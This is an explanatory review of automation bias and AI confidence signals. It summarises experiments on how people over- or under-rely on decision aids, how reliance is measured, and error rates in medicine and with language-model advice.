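# Automation bias and the misreading of AI confidence warnings

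## What a confidence signal says and how it should be used

A decision aid gives a person advice that they may accept or reject. Many aids also display a confidence signal, such as a percentage, word, colour or warning flag, to indicate how likely the advice on a particular case is to be right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 undergraduates each complete 200 missions in which they chose one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area. They had 25 seconds to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and a late answer counted as wrong. An aid recommended one of the vehicles, and 67 of the students also saw its confidence signal, which had two levels, the lower being "somewhat confident".

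The operator can err by accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) or by rejecting right advice (under-reliance). Automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own checking of the evidence, leads to over-reliance. A good confidence signal should reduce both errors, but whether it can depends on the signal and on how well the operator performs without any aid.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

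"Somewhat confident" means little without a frequency attached. Tatasciore and colleagues told the students that it meant 60% and that "highly confident" meant 90%, and arranged each block of 100 missions so that both figures were true. The first two rows below give their counts. The last row describes an invented aid that shows the same number on every mission.

| Signal on the display | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
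|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" (60%) | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| "Highly confident" (90%) | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| "75%" on every mission | 75 | 25 | 75% |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of advice that is right at that confidence. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) defines this formally: for every value b that the signal can take, the predicted outcome must occur in exactly a share b of the cases with that value. The invented aid meets this condition, but an operator who reads "75%" on 100 missions cannot tell from the signal which 25 have wrong advice.

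The constant signal cannot separate right advice from wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) measure this ability by how often a randomly chosen piece of right advice carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen piece of wrong advice. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, the constant signal scores 0.5 and the students' two-level signal scores 0.7.

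Li and Steyvers then tested whether the difference matters to people. They recruited 110 adults online, showed them three-second animations of coloured dots, and asked which of four colours was the most common. Each person answered, saw the aid's answer and its confidence, and could then revise. On their own, people were right 55% of the time. Four of the aids were each right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People's final accuracy was 67% when the aid's confidence did not separate them at all and 78% when it separated them almost perfectly. It was also 78% with a fifth aid, which was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was nearly perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. The participants saw the correct answer after every one of 100 trials, so they had a chance to learn how reliable the confidence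 signal was, which someone using an aid for the first time has not had.

A developer can often correct poor calibration after training by rescaling the confidence scores. Rescaling does not change how cases are ranked, so it does not make the scores better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Li and Steyvers point out that improving this separation usually requires changes to the model or its training. An aid with well-calibrated percentages may still be little help on a particular case.

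### When to follow the advice

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The advice is right with probability a, and the person alone is right with probability h, her unaided accuracy. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that all mistakes cost the same. If person and aid agree, she has nothing to decide. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong with probability a(1−h), and the reverse happens with probability h(1−a). Given a disagreement, then, the advice is right with probability

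a(1−h) / [a(1−h) + h(1−a)].

This exceeds one half when a(1−h) is greater than h(1−a). Multiply out, cancel the term ah on both sides, and what remains is a > h. She should follow the advice only if the aid, at the confidence it shows, is more accurate than she is alone. The students scored 82% to 84% in unaided practice, so h = 0.8 is close to their case:

| Advice right with probability | How often they disagree | Advice right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
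|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 44% | 27% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 69% | 97% |

An operator with h = 0.8 should therefore keep her own answer when the aid shows "somewhat confident" and take the aid's answer when it shows "highly confident". If the two signals are equally common, she is right 85% of the time, compared with 80% if she ignores the aid and 75% if she always follows it. With the constant signal, she does best by ignoring the aid, which leaves her at 80%.

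A beginner should respond differently to the same warning. Someone who is right 55% of the time alone does better to follow advice that has a 60% chance of being right. A low-confidence warning means the advice is more likely than usual to be wrong, but it may still be better than the reader's own guess. An untrained person who rejects every flagged recommendation may therefore make more mistakes.

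Li and Steyvers derive the same rule for confidence on a continuous scale. A person should follow the aid when its confidence is above the switch-point, where its accuracy equals her own, and rely on her own judgment when it is below. The rule assumes an ideal person who knows her own accuracy and the aid's accuracy at every level of confidence. Real people know neither for certain, and someone who overestimates her own accuracy, h, will think she doesn't need good advice.

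The two kinds of error seldom cost the same either. Suppose the aid reports a fault in a machine where the person sees none, half of all machines are faulty, and the aid and the person are each as accurate on faulty machines as on sound ones. If a missed fault costs M and a needless repair costs F, she should act on the report when the chance that it is right exceeds F/(F+M). At a = 0.6 that chance is 27%, so she should follow even this weak advice once a miss costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a needless repair. Conversely, if the aid reports no fault at a = 0.9 and she thinks there is one, she should overrule it once a miss costs more than 2.25 times as much as a needless repair.

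The assumption of independence also fails in practice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on matters from skin lesions to fake videos. When one person was right and the aid was wrong, a second person who had not seen the advice sided against the aid only 47% of the time, so some cases evidently mislead both people and aids.

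Shared errors do not move the threshold itself, because a minus h always equals the share of cases where only the aid is right minus the share where only the operator is right. They do make agreement less reassuring. If h = 0.8 and a = 0.9, but both are wrong together in 8% of cases instead of the 2% expected under independence, disagreements fall from 26% of cases to 14%, and the chance that a shared answer is right falls from 97% to 91%. A more practical problem is that h may be lower on flagged cases. If the cases that lower an aid's confidence are also hard for people, an operator who is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 55% of the time on the flagged ones, and then she should follow the advice she was about to reject. She should compare a with her accuracy on that kind of case, not her overall accuracy.

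The doctor's own knowledge complicates matters further. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that someone who relies only on a calibrated signal does best with a simple cut-off. They also prove that when the doctor also uses her own confidence, there are situations in which the best policy sometimes makes her less willing to act as her confidence or the signal's rises, even though the signal is perfectly calibrated. This can happen because calibration is an average. A figure of 90% can be accurate across all patients given that figure but wrong for those about whom the doctor has strong doubts, perhaps because she has seen something that the aid's data leave out. The theorem does not establish how common such situations are.

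### When to check

Accepting and rejecting are not the only options, since a person can also go back to the evidence. A check pays when

(chance of an error) × (chance of catching it) × (cost of the error) > cost of the time spent.

Suppose a wrong decision causes ten minutes of rework and a one-minute check catches half of all errors. Checking then saves time on average whenever the decision has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the user has no view of her own and plans to accept the advice, she should check it at 60% confidence but not at 90%. The table above shows how this changes if she has already answered with h = 0.8. When low-confidence advice matches her answer, the chance of error is 14%, which is below the threshold. When high-confidence advice contradicts her, she should follow it, but the chance of error is still 31%, making this the case most worth checking. If an error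 causes a hundred minutes of rework, the threshold drops to 2% and every case is worth checking. Haste raises the threshold because the minute spent checking is harder to spare.

The effort needed to check an answer also depends on what the aid displays. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) contrasts two tasks. An aid that labels a maze solvable can draw the path, which a person can trace in far less time than it takes to solve the maze. An aid that labels a film review positive can highlight the words that most influenced the label, but the reader must still read the whole review to check whether the label is right. People do seem to weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes evidence that people over-rely less when a right answer is worth much more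 to them, as with an email to one's boss compared with the mood of a tweet.

### How researchers measure reliance

The obvious measure is how much wrong advice people reject, and it misleads. A person who rejects everything rejects all the wrong advice. Signal detection theory, a model of how observers pick out a signal from noise, keeps two things apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Response bias, written c, is her general leaning towards agreeing or disagreeing with the aid, whatever the quality of the advice. Let H be the share of right advice she accepts and FA the share of wrong advice she accepts. With z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

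d′ = z(H) − z(FA)  and  c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)].

A positive c means a leaning towards rejection, a negative c a leaning towards acceptance.

Someone who accepts 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d′ (ability to tell right advice from wrong) of 1 and a c (bias toward rejecting advice) of 0. Suppose a colleague's bad experience makes her warier, so that c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays at 1. She now rejects 84% of wrong advice, up from 69%, but accepts only 50% of right advice. In a two-choice task where 75 of 100 recommendations are right, her correct decisions drop from 69 to about 59, yet an experimenter who counted only the rejected wrong advice would report an improvement.

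In the data of Berger and colleagues, people disagreed with the aid in about a third of cases. They then adopted 34% of the right advice and rejected 80% of the wrong advice. This gives a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly +0.6, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong leaning towards their own first answer. The aid was right in about 21 of these disputes for every 13 in which the person was right. Always accepting its advice would have given the right answer in about 62% of disputes, compared with the roughly 52% that people achieved. These averages cover very different tasks, so they don't describe any particular workplace, but they show that resisting bad advice can lower overall accuracy when people also reject good advice.

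Among the 67 students who saw confidence labels, the label changed response bias but not sensitivity. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% of right advice and rejected 74% of wrong advice. This is roughly what one should expect, because the signal doesn't distinguish between missions with the same label. It can make people more or less willing to agree, but it can't help them tell right advice from wrong within a label.

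Many studies still use cruder measures. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the aid and eight how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people were right to follow the aid. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if an aid is right two times in three and people follow it two times in three, their joint accuracy could be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%, depending on which advice they override. Accuracy alone can also miss differences in how people decide. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants with different interfaces scored about the same overall, but those whose interface led with a recommendation required less evidence before deciding.

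Better study designs record people's own answers before showing them the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. Researchers can then count how often people switch to the aid's answer when they were wrong and the aid was right (relative AI reliance), and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the aid was wrong (relative self-reliance). Without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who agreed with the aid's error was following the aid or would have made the same mistake alone.

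Even these counts grade people by outcomes, which Fok and Weld think is unfair. If two loan applicants look identical and the aid gives the same advice on both, but one repays and the other defaults, the same decision counts as good reliance in one case and bad in the other. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the aid could be expected to do better than the person. An operator who applies the follow-or-reject rule perfectly over 100 missions will still give up about four right answers for wrong advice and reject right advice about six times, so no experiment should treat zero errors as the standard.

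In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance as the probability that a person follows the aid when the two disagree. They compare this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and measure the shortfall in payoffs, which can reflect some errors being worse than others. They then split the shortfall into the loss from following the aid too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions whose designers had blamed over-reliance. People did follow the aid more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of it came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions.

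## Automation bias and how often it occurs

In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied pilots in cockpits where computers had taken over much of the monitoring. They saw pilots act on the computer's output without looking for evidence themselves, and called this shortcut automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through everything they already have.

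A person who takes this shortcut makes a commission error when she acts on wrong advice. In one of Mosier and Skitka's simulator experiments, every pilot who received a false alert to shut down an engine shut it down, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

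An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, a legal article, describes cancer specialists using a computer system that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Faced with an ambiguous image, they took the absence of marks as reassurance and did not call the patient back for further examination.

The balance between the two errors varies by task. Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis reviewing the field, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reports a 55% omission rate in a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues, while two studies by Skitka and colleagues found more commission than omission errors.

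### Complacency, anchoring and deference

Complacency is lax monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey compared it with automation bias and found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for an operator's attention. A pilot who is too busy with the radio to look at the engine display is complacent, while one who acts on an alert from that display without looking at the other gauges shows automation bias. Either habit can produce an omission error, so commission errors are clearer evidence of automation bias.

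Automation bias can also occur when the operator isn't busy. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research in *Automation bias and verification complexity* and found the bias in people who had only one task. These people were typically making a diagnosis with an aid whose output was hard to verify.

Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, explain the usual way to measure how far people move towards advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F her final estimate, the weight of advice is

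(F − I) / (A − I).

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the aid's figure is 60%, and she settles on 50%. Her weight of advice, the fraction of the distance she moved towards the aid's figure, is 0.5. That is generally reasonable when the advice is well intentioned and independent of her own estimate, and people on average move only about 30% of the way. A shift towards the aid's figure is therefore not by itself a sign of a fault. Automation bias means not checking the evidence, whereas anchoring can also distort the judgement of someone who checks carefully, because the aid's figure affects where she starts.

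Some of this behaviour may have little to do with machines. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people made decisions about teachers with the help of numeric predictions. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert, and the civil servants in the third experiment were less likely to follow the algorithm. These results are evidence against a special deference to computers, but they do not show whether people follow both sources too readily.

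Automation bias is hardest to distinguish from reasonable deference. People who follow an aid because it is more accurate than they are will repeat its mistakes, and an observer who sees only their answers cannot tell them from people who have stopped thinking.

### Error rates in medicine

The best data on how often automation bias occurs come from medicine. In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed studies with a focus on healthcare and observed that most showed better overall performance with an aid but often did not account for the new errors it introduced. In her thesis, Goddard considers negative consultations, in which advice changes a right first answer to a wrong one, the clearest measure of the bias because they exclude people who would have been wrong without the advice.

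Four studies of text-based aids reported negative consultations, in which a correct answer became wrong after the user consulted the aid. Friedman and colleagues (1999) found them in 6% of cases and the opposite, a missed diagnosis that appeared after the consultation, in 12%. Westbrook and colleagues (2005) found negative consultations in 7% of cases, Berner and colleagues (2003) in 8% (21 of 272), and McKibbon and Fridsma (2006) in 11%. The doctors in McKibbon and Fridsma's study looked up answers in electronic sources of their own choosing, which is quite different from using an aid that gives advice on a particular patient. Rosbach and colleagues later found a rate of about 7% among pathologists.

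These rates look small partly because they are shares of all cases, including those in which nobody could have made the error. Westbrook's clinicians were right in 29% of cases before they used the system and gave up a right answer in 7% of all cases, so they lost about a quarter of their initial right answers. It would be more useful to know how often people give up a right answer when the advice is wrong. The studies Goddard reviewed seldom stated how accurate the aid was, so readers cannot calculate this rate.

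Goddard also pooled four experiments, by Hillson, Tsai, Southern and Sowan, that compared people who had a faulty aid with people who had none. Her counts of wrong decisions were:

| Experiment | Task | Wrong with faulty aid | Wrong without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | Reading electrocardiograms | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai, 2003 | Reading electrocardiograms | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
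| Sowan, 2006 | Checking drug orders | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern, 2009 | Reading electrocardiograms | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

In Goddard's weighted analysis of the experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Rosbach and colleagues mistakenly credit this often-repeated figure to Lyell and Coiera. The 26% is a relative increase; in absolute terms, errors rose by about 12 percentage points, from 42% to 54%. Most of the people who agreed with a faulty aid would therefore probably have been wrong without it. An experimenter with no control group who blamed the aid for the whole 54% would overstate its effect more than fourfold.

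The pool contains only four experiments, three of them on electrocardiograms. In the fourth, Sowan's nurses looked for mistakes in computer-generated or handwritten drug orders, which only loosely count as advice. Following wrong advice could still have serious consequences. In Southern's experiment, 17 of 56 doctors who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not see it.

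Lyell and Coiera complain that few studies test automation bias against a control condition. One that does is *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs in simulated cases with and without an automated aid. When the aid was wrong, omission errors rose by 24.5% to 33.3% compared with no aid, depending on the kind of case. The rate of commission errors, in which students accepted a false alert, was 52% to 66%. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases changed the bias.

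Some studies in which people could have shown automation bias found none. Goddard cites one by Moberg on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images. The software's false marks were generally on things that don't mislead human readers, so the readers found them fairly easy to dismiss.

### Advice from language models

Researchers have shown that wrong advice from language models changes people's answers. The models' fluent prose might make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this idea plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

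*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial with doctors in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in critically evaluating their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

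*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If the groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both had sound advice, the gap in correct top choices on the other three was about 29 points.

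That difference has two possible explanations, and the trial cannot separate them because no group worked without ChatGPT. The flawed recommendations may have led doctors away from diagnoses they would have reached alone. Or the doctors may have found those patients difficult to diagnose, and the other group did better because it received correct recommendations. The trial shows that the quality of advice strongly affects trained doctors' diagnoses even when they are free to ignore it, but not how flawed advice compares with no advice.

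Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, included people without AI. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost every question wrong.

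In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so a repeat of the experiment used wrong answers prepared in advance. People without the advice then declined 44% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 3%. The last experiment displayed the advice automatically, and again almost nobody declined.

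Financial incentives made only a modest difference. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Among these participants, those with AI declined 2% to 8% of the questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it.

One experiment asked people how confident they were. Without payments, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI, while the shares of correct answers were 28% and 10%, respectively. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may lower the threshold at which people decide they know enough to answer. Their confidence figures permit a simpler explanation, which is that the threshold stayed the same and people mistakenly believed the AI's advice. With payments, people won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, so answering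 was worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above one half. If the ratings are percentages, participants with both AI and payments were 73.5% sure on average, enough to justify answering, but they were right only 17% of the time.

Marcoccia and colleagues describe similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy and found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. IBM Think, a technology news site, notes that the preprint on the "I don't know" experiments has not passed peer review, that the stakes were low, and that the researchers chose both the obscure questions and a model that would fail on them. The experiments did not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

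### Is it a bias to follow a good aid?

Even an ideal operator of the uninhabited vehicles, who follows the aid only when it is more likely to be right, loses about four right answers in every 100 missions by following it. That is a negative-consultation rate of 4% without any bias. The medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, but they also found gains. Friedman's doctors gained two correct diagnoses for every one they lost. Westbrook's clinicians went from 29% right to 50%, even though 7% of their answers changed from right to wrong. The system must therefore have corrected a wrong answer in 28% of cases, four times as often as it led clinicians to abandon a right one.

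There is a strong objection that people who make errors on wrong advice may still be following a sensible policy of trusting the aid, and most of the evidence above does not rule this out. Even to show that the advice caused an error, a researcher needs each person's first answer or a control group without the aid. In a 2025 experiment on reading X-rays, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants answered before and after they saw the AI's output. Wrong output lowered their accuracy by 4.8 points and correct output raised it by 13.4. At those rates, the AI would have to be wrong in almost three out of four cases before people did better without it. This design can measure how much wrong advice lowers accuracy, but it can't show that participants trusted the AI too much, because wrong advice would also lower the accuracy of people who sensibly trusted a useful aid.

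Whether it is reasonable to follow advice depends on what a person knows when she decides. The experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues worked only because participants did not know that the questions suited the model so badly. Someone used to chatbots that are mostly right had grounds to expect the same here, and newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly when the researchers tried them. Marcoccia and colleagues are therefore too hasty in believing that their design removes the objection because nobody can sensibly delegate to a tool that is nearly always wrong.

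The payments provide better evidence of bias. In the first experiment with a reminder of the stakes before every question, payments raised the accuracy of people with AI from 11% to 16% and made no difference to people without it. People who stood to lose money also requested advice less often, 4.53 times in six questions instead of 5.27. The advice was equally bad either way, so some participants evidently used it less carefully than they could have when no money was at stake. But saving effort when nothing depends on the answer is fairly sensible, and the improvement was small.

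To show that someone deferred too much, a researcher must establish what that person could have known. One way is to tell participants how reliable the advice is, record their own answers before they see it, and compare their decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Tatasciore and colleagues told their students how reliable the advice was, and Guo and colleagues provide a method for comparing decisions with the ideal. In the law-school experiment, this comparison showed that following the aid too often, the expected fault, explained very little of the loss relative to the ideal.

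Another way to measure automation bias is to make evidence against the advice easily available and record whether people look at it. This is the most direct test, because the definition of automation bias concerns the checking that the aid replaces. In simulated electronic prescribing, fewer people opened the relevant drug references when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. But skipping a check is a mistake only if the check was worth the time. A minute with the reference is almost certainly worth it for a real prescription that could harm a patient, but some participants may have checked less because nobody gets hurt in a simulation.

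### Why better aids have errors that are harder to catch

An aid with a good record gives its users a good reason to doubt their own objections. Signal detection theory shows how far this goes. Take a person whose ability to tell right advice from wrong is fixed at d′ = 1, in a task with two possible answers where all mistakes cost the same. If a share p of the advice is right, the response bias that gives her the fewest wrong decisions is

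c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′.

As p rises, c becomes more negative, which means that she should lean further towards acceptance:

| Advice right | Best response bias c | Wrong advice she rejects | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31 |
| 75% | −1.1 | 27% | 22 |
| 95% | −2.9 | under 1% | 5 |

As the aid improves, she makes fewer mistakes overall but catches a smaller share of the aid's errors. An experimenter who scored her by the wrong advice she accepted would conclude that she had become badly biased, even though she responded optimally in every row. She would do better only if she could tell right advice from wrong more accurately. With d′ = 2, she would still reject about a third of the 95% aid's wrong advice under the best policy.

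Real people also stop checking the AI's recommendations. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians whose AI rarely errs may become less vigilant over time and miss the few errors that occur. Goddard cites monitoring experiments in which people performed better with a less reliable system because they were less complacent, although one study she cites puts the limit at about 70% reliability, below which performance suffers or people stop using the aid. Complacent people form no doubts about a recommendation because they never examine it, whereas the person in the table examines each one and accepts it despite her doubts.

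A short run of good advice may be enough to make people trust an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

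The errors may also change. Developers can most easily find and fix mistakes that look absurd, so those that remain are more likely to resemble right answers. Moberg's readers could dismiss the software's false marks because a human would not have made them. Users have no such clue if an aid errs on the same cases as they do, and d′ then falls when the aid's good record gives them the least reason to check its answers.

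## How confidence scores change what people accept

The few errors a good aid makes are hard to catch. A confidence signal could help people tell right advice from wrong by marking the cases where the aid is most likely to be wrong. But people may just agree more readily when the signal is high and less readily when it is low, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In experiments, people usually shift their agreement this way, but their decisions improve much less often.

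### The uninhabited-vehicle experiment

Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning their 131 students to complete the 200 missions with or without the 60% and 90% confidence labels. Students had up to 25 seconds for each mission. The aid was right 75% of the time for both groups. After every mission, all the students learned whether they and the aid had been right.

The last two columns of the table divide the labelled group's missions by label.

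| | No labels (64 students) | Labels (67 students) | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias, c | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Seconds per correct decision | 11.3 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.3 |

The two groups were almost identical on every measure, including their ratings of workload and trust. But the students who saw labels clearly used them, agreeing with the aid more, deciding 1.7 seconds faster and finding the work slightly easier when it was labelled "highly confident". Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change. These shifts roughly cancelled out over the whole experiment because the two labels appeared equally often.

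Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that students who saw a "somewhat confident" label might go back to the display of the aid's reasons. The students did take longer on missions with that label, but a fuller display of reasons helped them no more when they had labels than when they didn't.

### What the labels were worth

In practice missions without the aid, the students were right about 83% of the time. An operator who accepted all "highly confident" advice and otherwise decided alone would be right on 86.5 missions in 100. She would get 45 of the 50 "highly confident" ones right and 83% of the other 50, or 41.5. Based on the acceptance rates in the table, the students with labels were right on about 85 missions in 100 and those without labels on about 84. The labels therefore led to at most one more correct decision per 100 missions, and the simple rule would have added another one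 and a half.

Participants lost a little accuracy on both kinds of mission. With "highly confident" advice, they caught about three of the aid's five errors but rejected four of its 45 correct recommendations, so they would have done slightly better by accepting everything. With "somewhat confident" advice, they were right 82% of the time, about as often as in practice without any aid.

The gap of one and a half missions is a rough estimate because it assumes that students deciding alone would have been right on 83% of both kinds of mission. Equal accuracy on the two kinds is plausible, because the researchers assigned the labels at random among missions with right advice and, separately, among those with wrong advice. But the aid was wrong on 40% of the "somewhat confident" missions and only 10% of the others. If the missions it got wrong were also harder for people, the students' unaided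 accuracy would have been below 83% on the "somewhat confident" ones. However, the 83% comes from 20 practice missions at the start, and the students may well have improved over the next 200.

Response bias shows more clearly that the students could have done better on the "highly confident" missions. The formula for the best response bias, ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′, gives −0.22 for the "somewhat confident" missions, where the students averaged −0.23. It gives −1.2 for the "highly confident" missions, where they averaged only −0.53. An operator with the best bias would have accepted 98% of the right advice on the "highly confident" missions and rejected only 37% of the wrong advice. She would have been right on about 92% of those missions, compared with 88% for the students.

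By this calculation, the students trusted the "highly confident" label too little, even though the fall in rejected wrong advice from 74% to 64% looks like automation bias caused by that label. They responded about correctly to the low-confidence warning. The estimate is imprecise because each student saw wrong "highly confident" advice on only ten missions in the whole experiment.

The experiment was also unlikely to detect a difference between the groups. Even if the students with labels had shown the best possible bias on every mission, their sensitivity over all missions would have risen by only about 0.2, because they would have agreed more often on missions where the advice was more often right. Individual students varied so much that the difference between two groups of this size has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. The finding of 1.98 against 1.99 rules out a large benefit,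 but the experiment could not have confirmed the small one that these labels offered.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, found a stronger shift and viewed it more negatively, comparing it to automation bias. They showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether an enemy target was present. An aid then gave a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75% that there was a target, and targets were present at those rates. When the images were poor, students falsely reported a target on 41%, 58% and 81% of target-free trials at the three confidence levels, compared with 57% when they had no aid. With good images, the rates were lower but rose in the same way.

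But a higher false-alarm rate is the right response when targets are more common. The students' averages imply that they were right on about 70% of the trials marked 75% when the images were good, and about 64% when the images were poor. Someone who reported a target every time would have been right on 75%. The aid's reputation also influenced the students when the images were poor. When it was 75% confident, those who believed it was an advanced system reported a target in 20.3 of 24 trials, compared with 17.8 for those who believed it was obsolete. The false alarms count as harmful only if a needless alert is worse than a missed target, and the experiment set no penalty for either.

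### Null results from other tasks

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy gave confidence scores a fairer test by training people until they were nearly as accurate as the AI. They recruited 72 people online to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each person made 40 predictions, earning five cents for a right one and losing two cents for a wrong one. Participants answered first, then chose between their own answer and the AI's. A ten-second countdown before they could submit discouraged rushing.

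Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence expressed as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people. They switched to the AI more often than the others, and the difference came almost entirely from cases where its confidence was above 80%. Without scores, people switched at about the same rate at every level of confidence. The pattern was the same among participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without seeing its prediction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but the scores did not improve final accuracy.

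Their explanation is that the same cases were hard for both the AI and the participants. People were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, people were also unsure, and their own answers were no better. When its confidence was high, people usually agreed with it already, so few answers were left to change. Following the AI every time was the best simple policy, and a confidence score could have improved on it only if people also knew which of their own answers to trust.

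Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by telling them that the AI had not been given a person's marital status, the most informative item. This made no difference to how often they switched. The AI was almost as accurate without that item (83% against 84% on a test set), so they had little reason to trust it less. With only nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

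Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested whether a graded signal helps people more than plain advice. Participants, mostly young adults at an Australian university, judged whether random-dot images were mainly blue or mainly orange, with no time limit. An aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer before each image appeared. In the first experiment, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14", and in the second it named only the colour.

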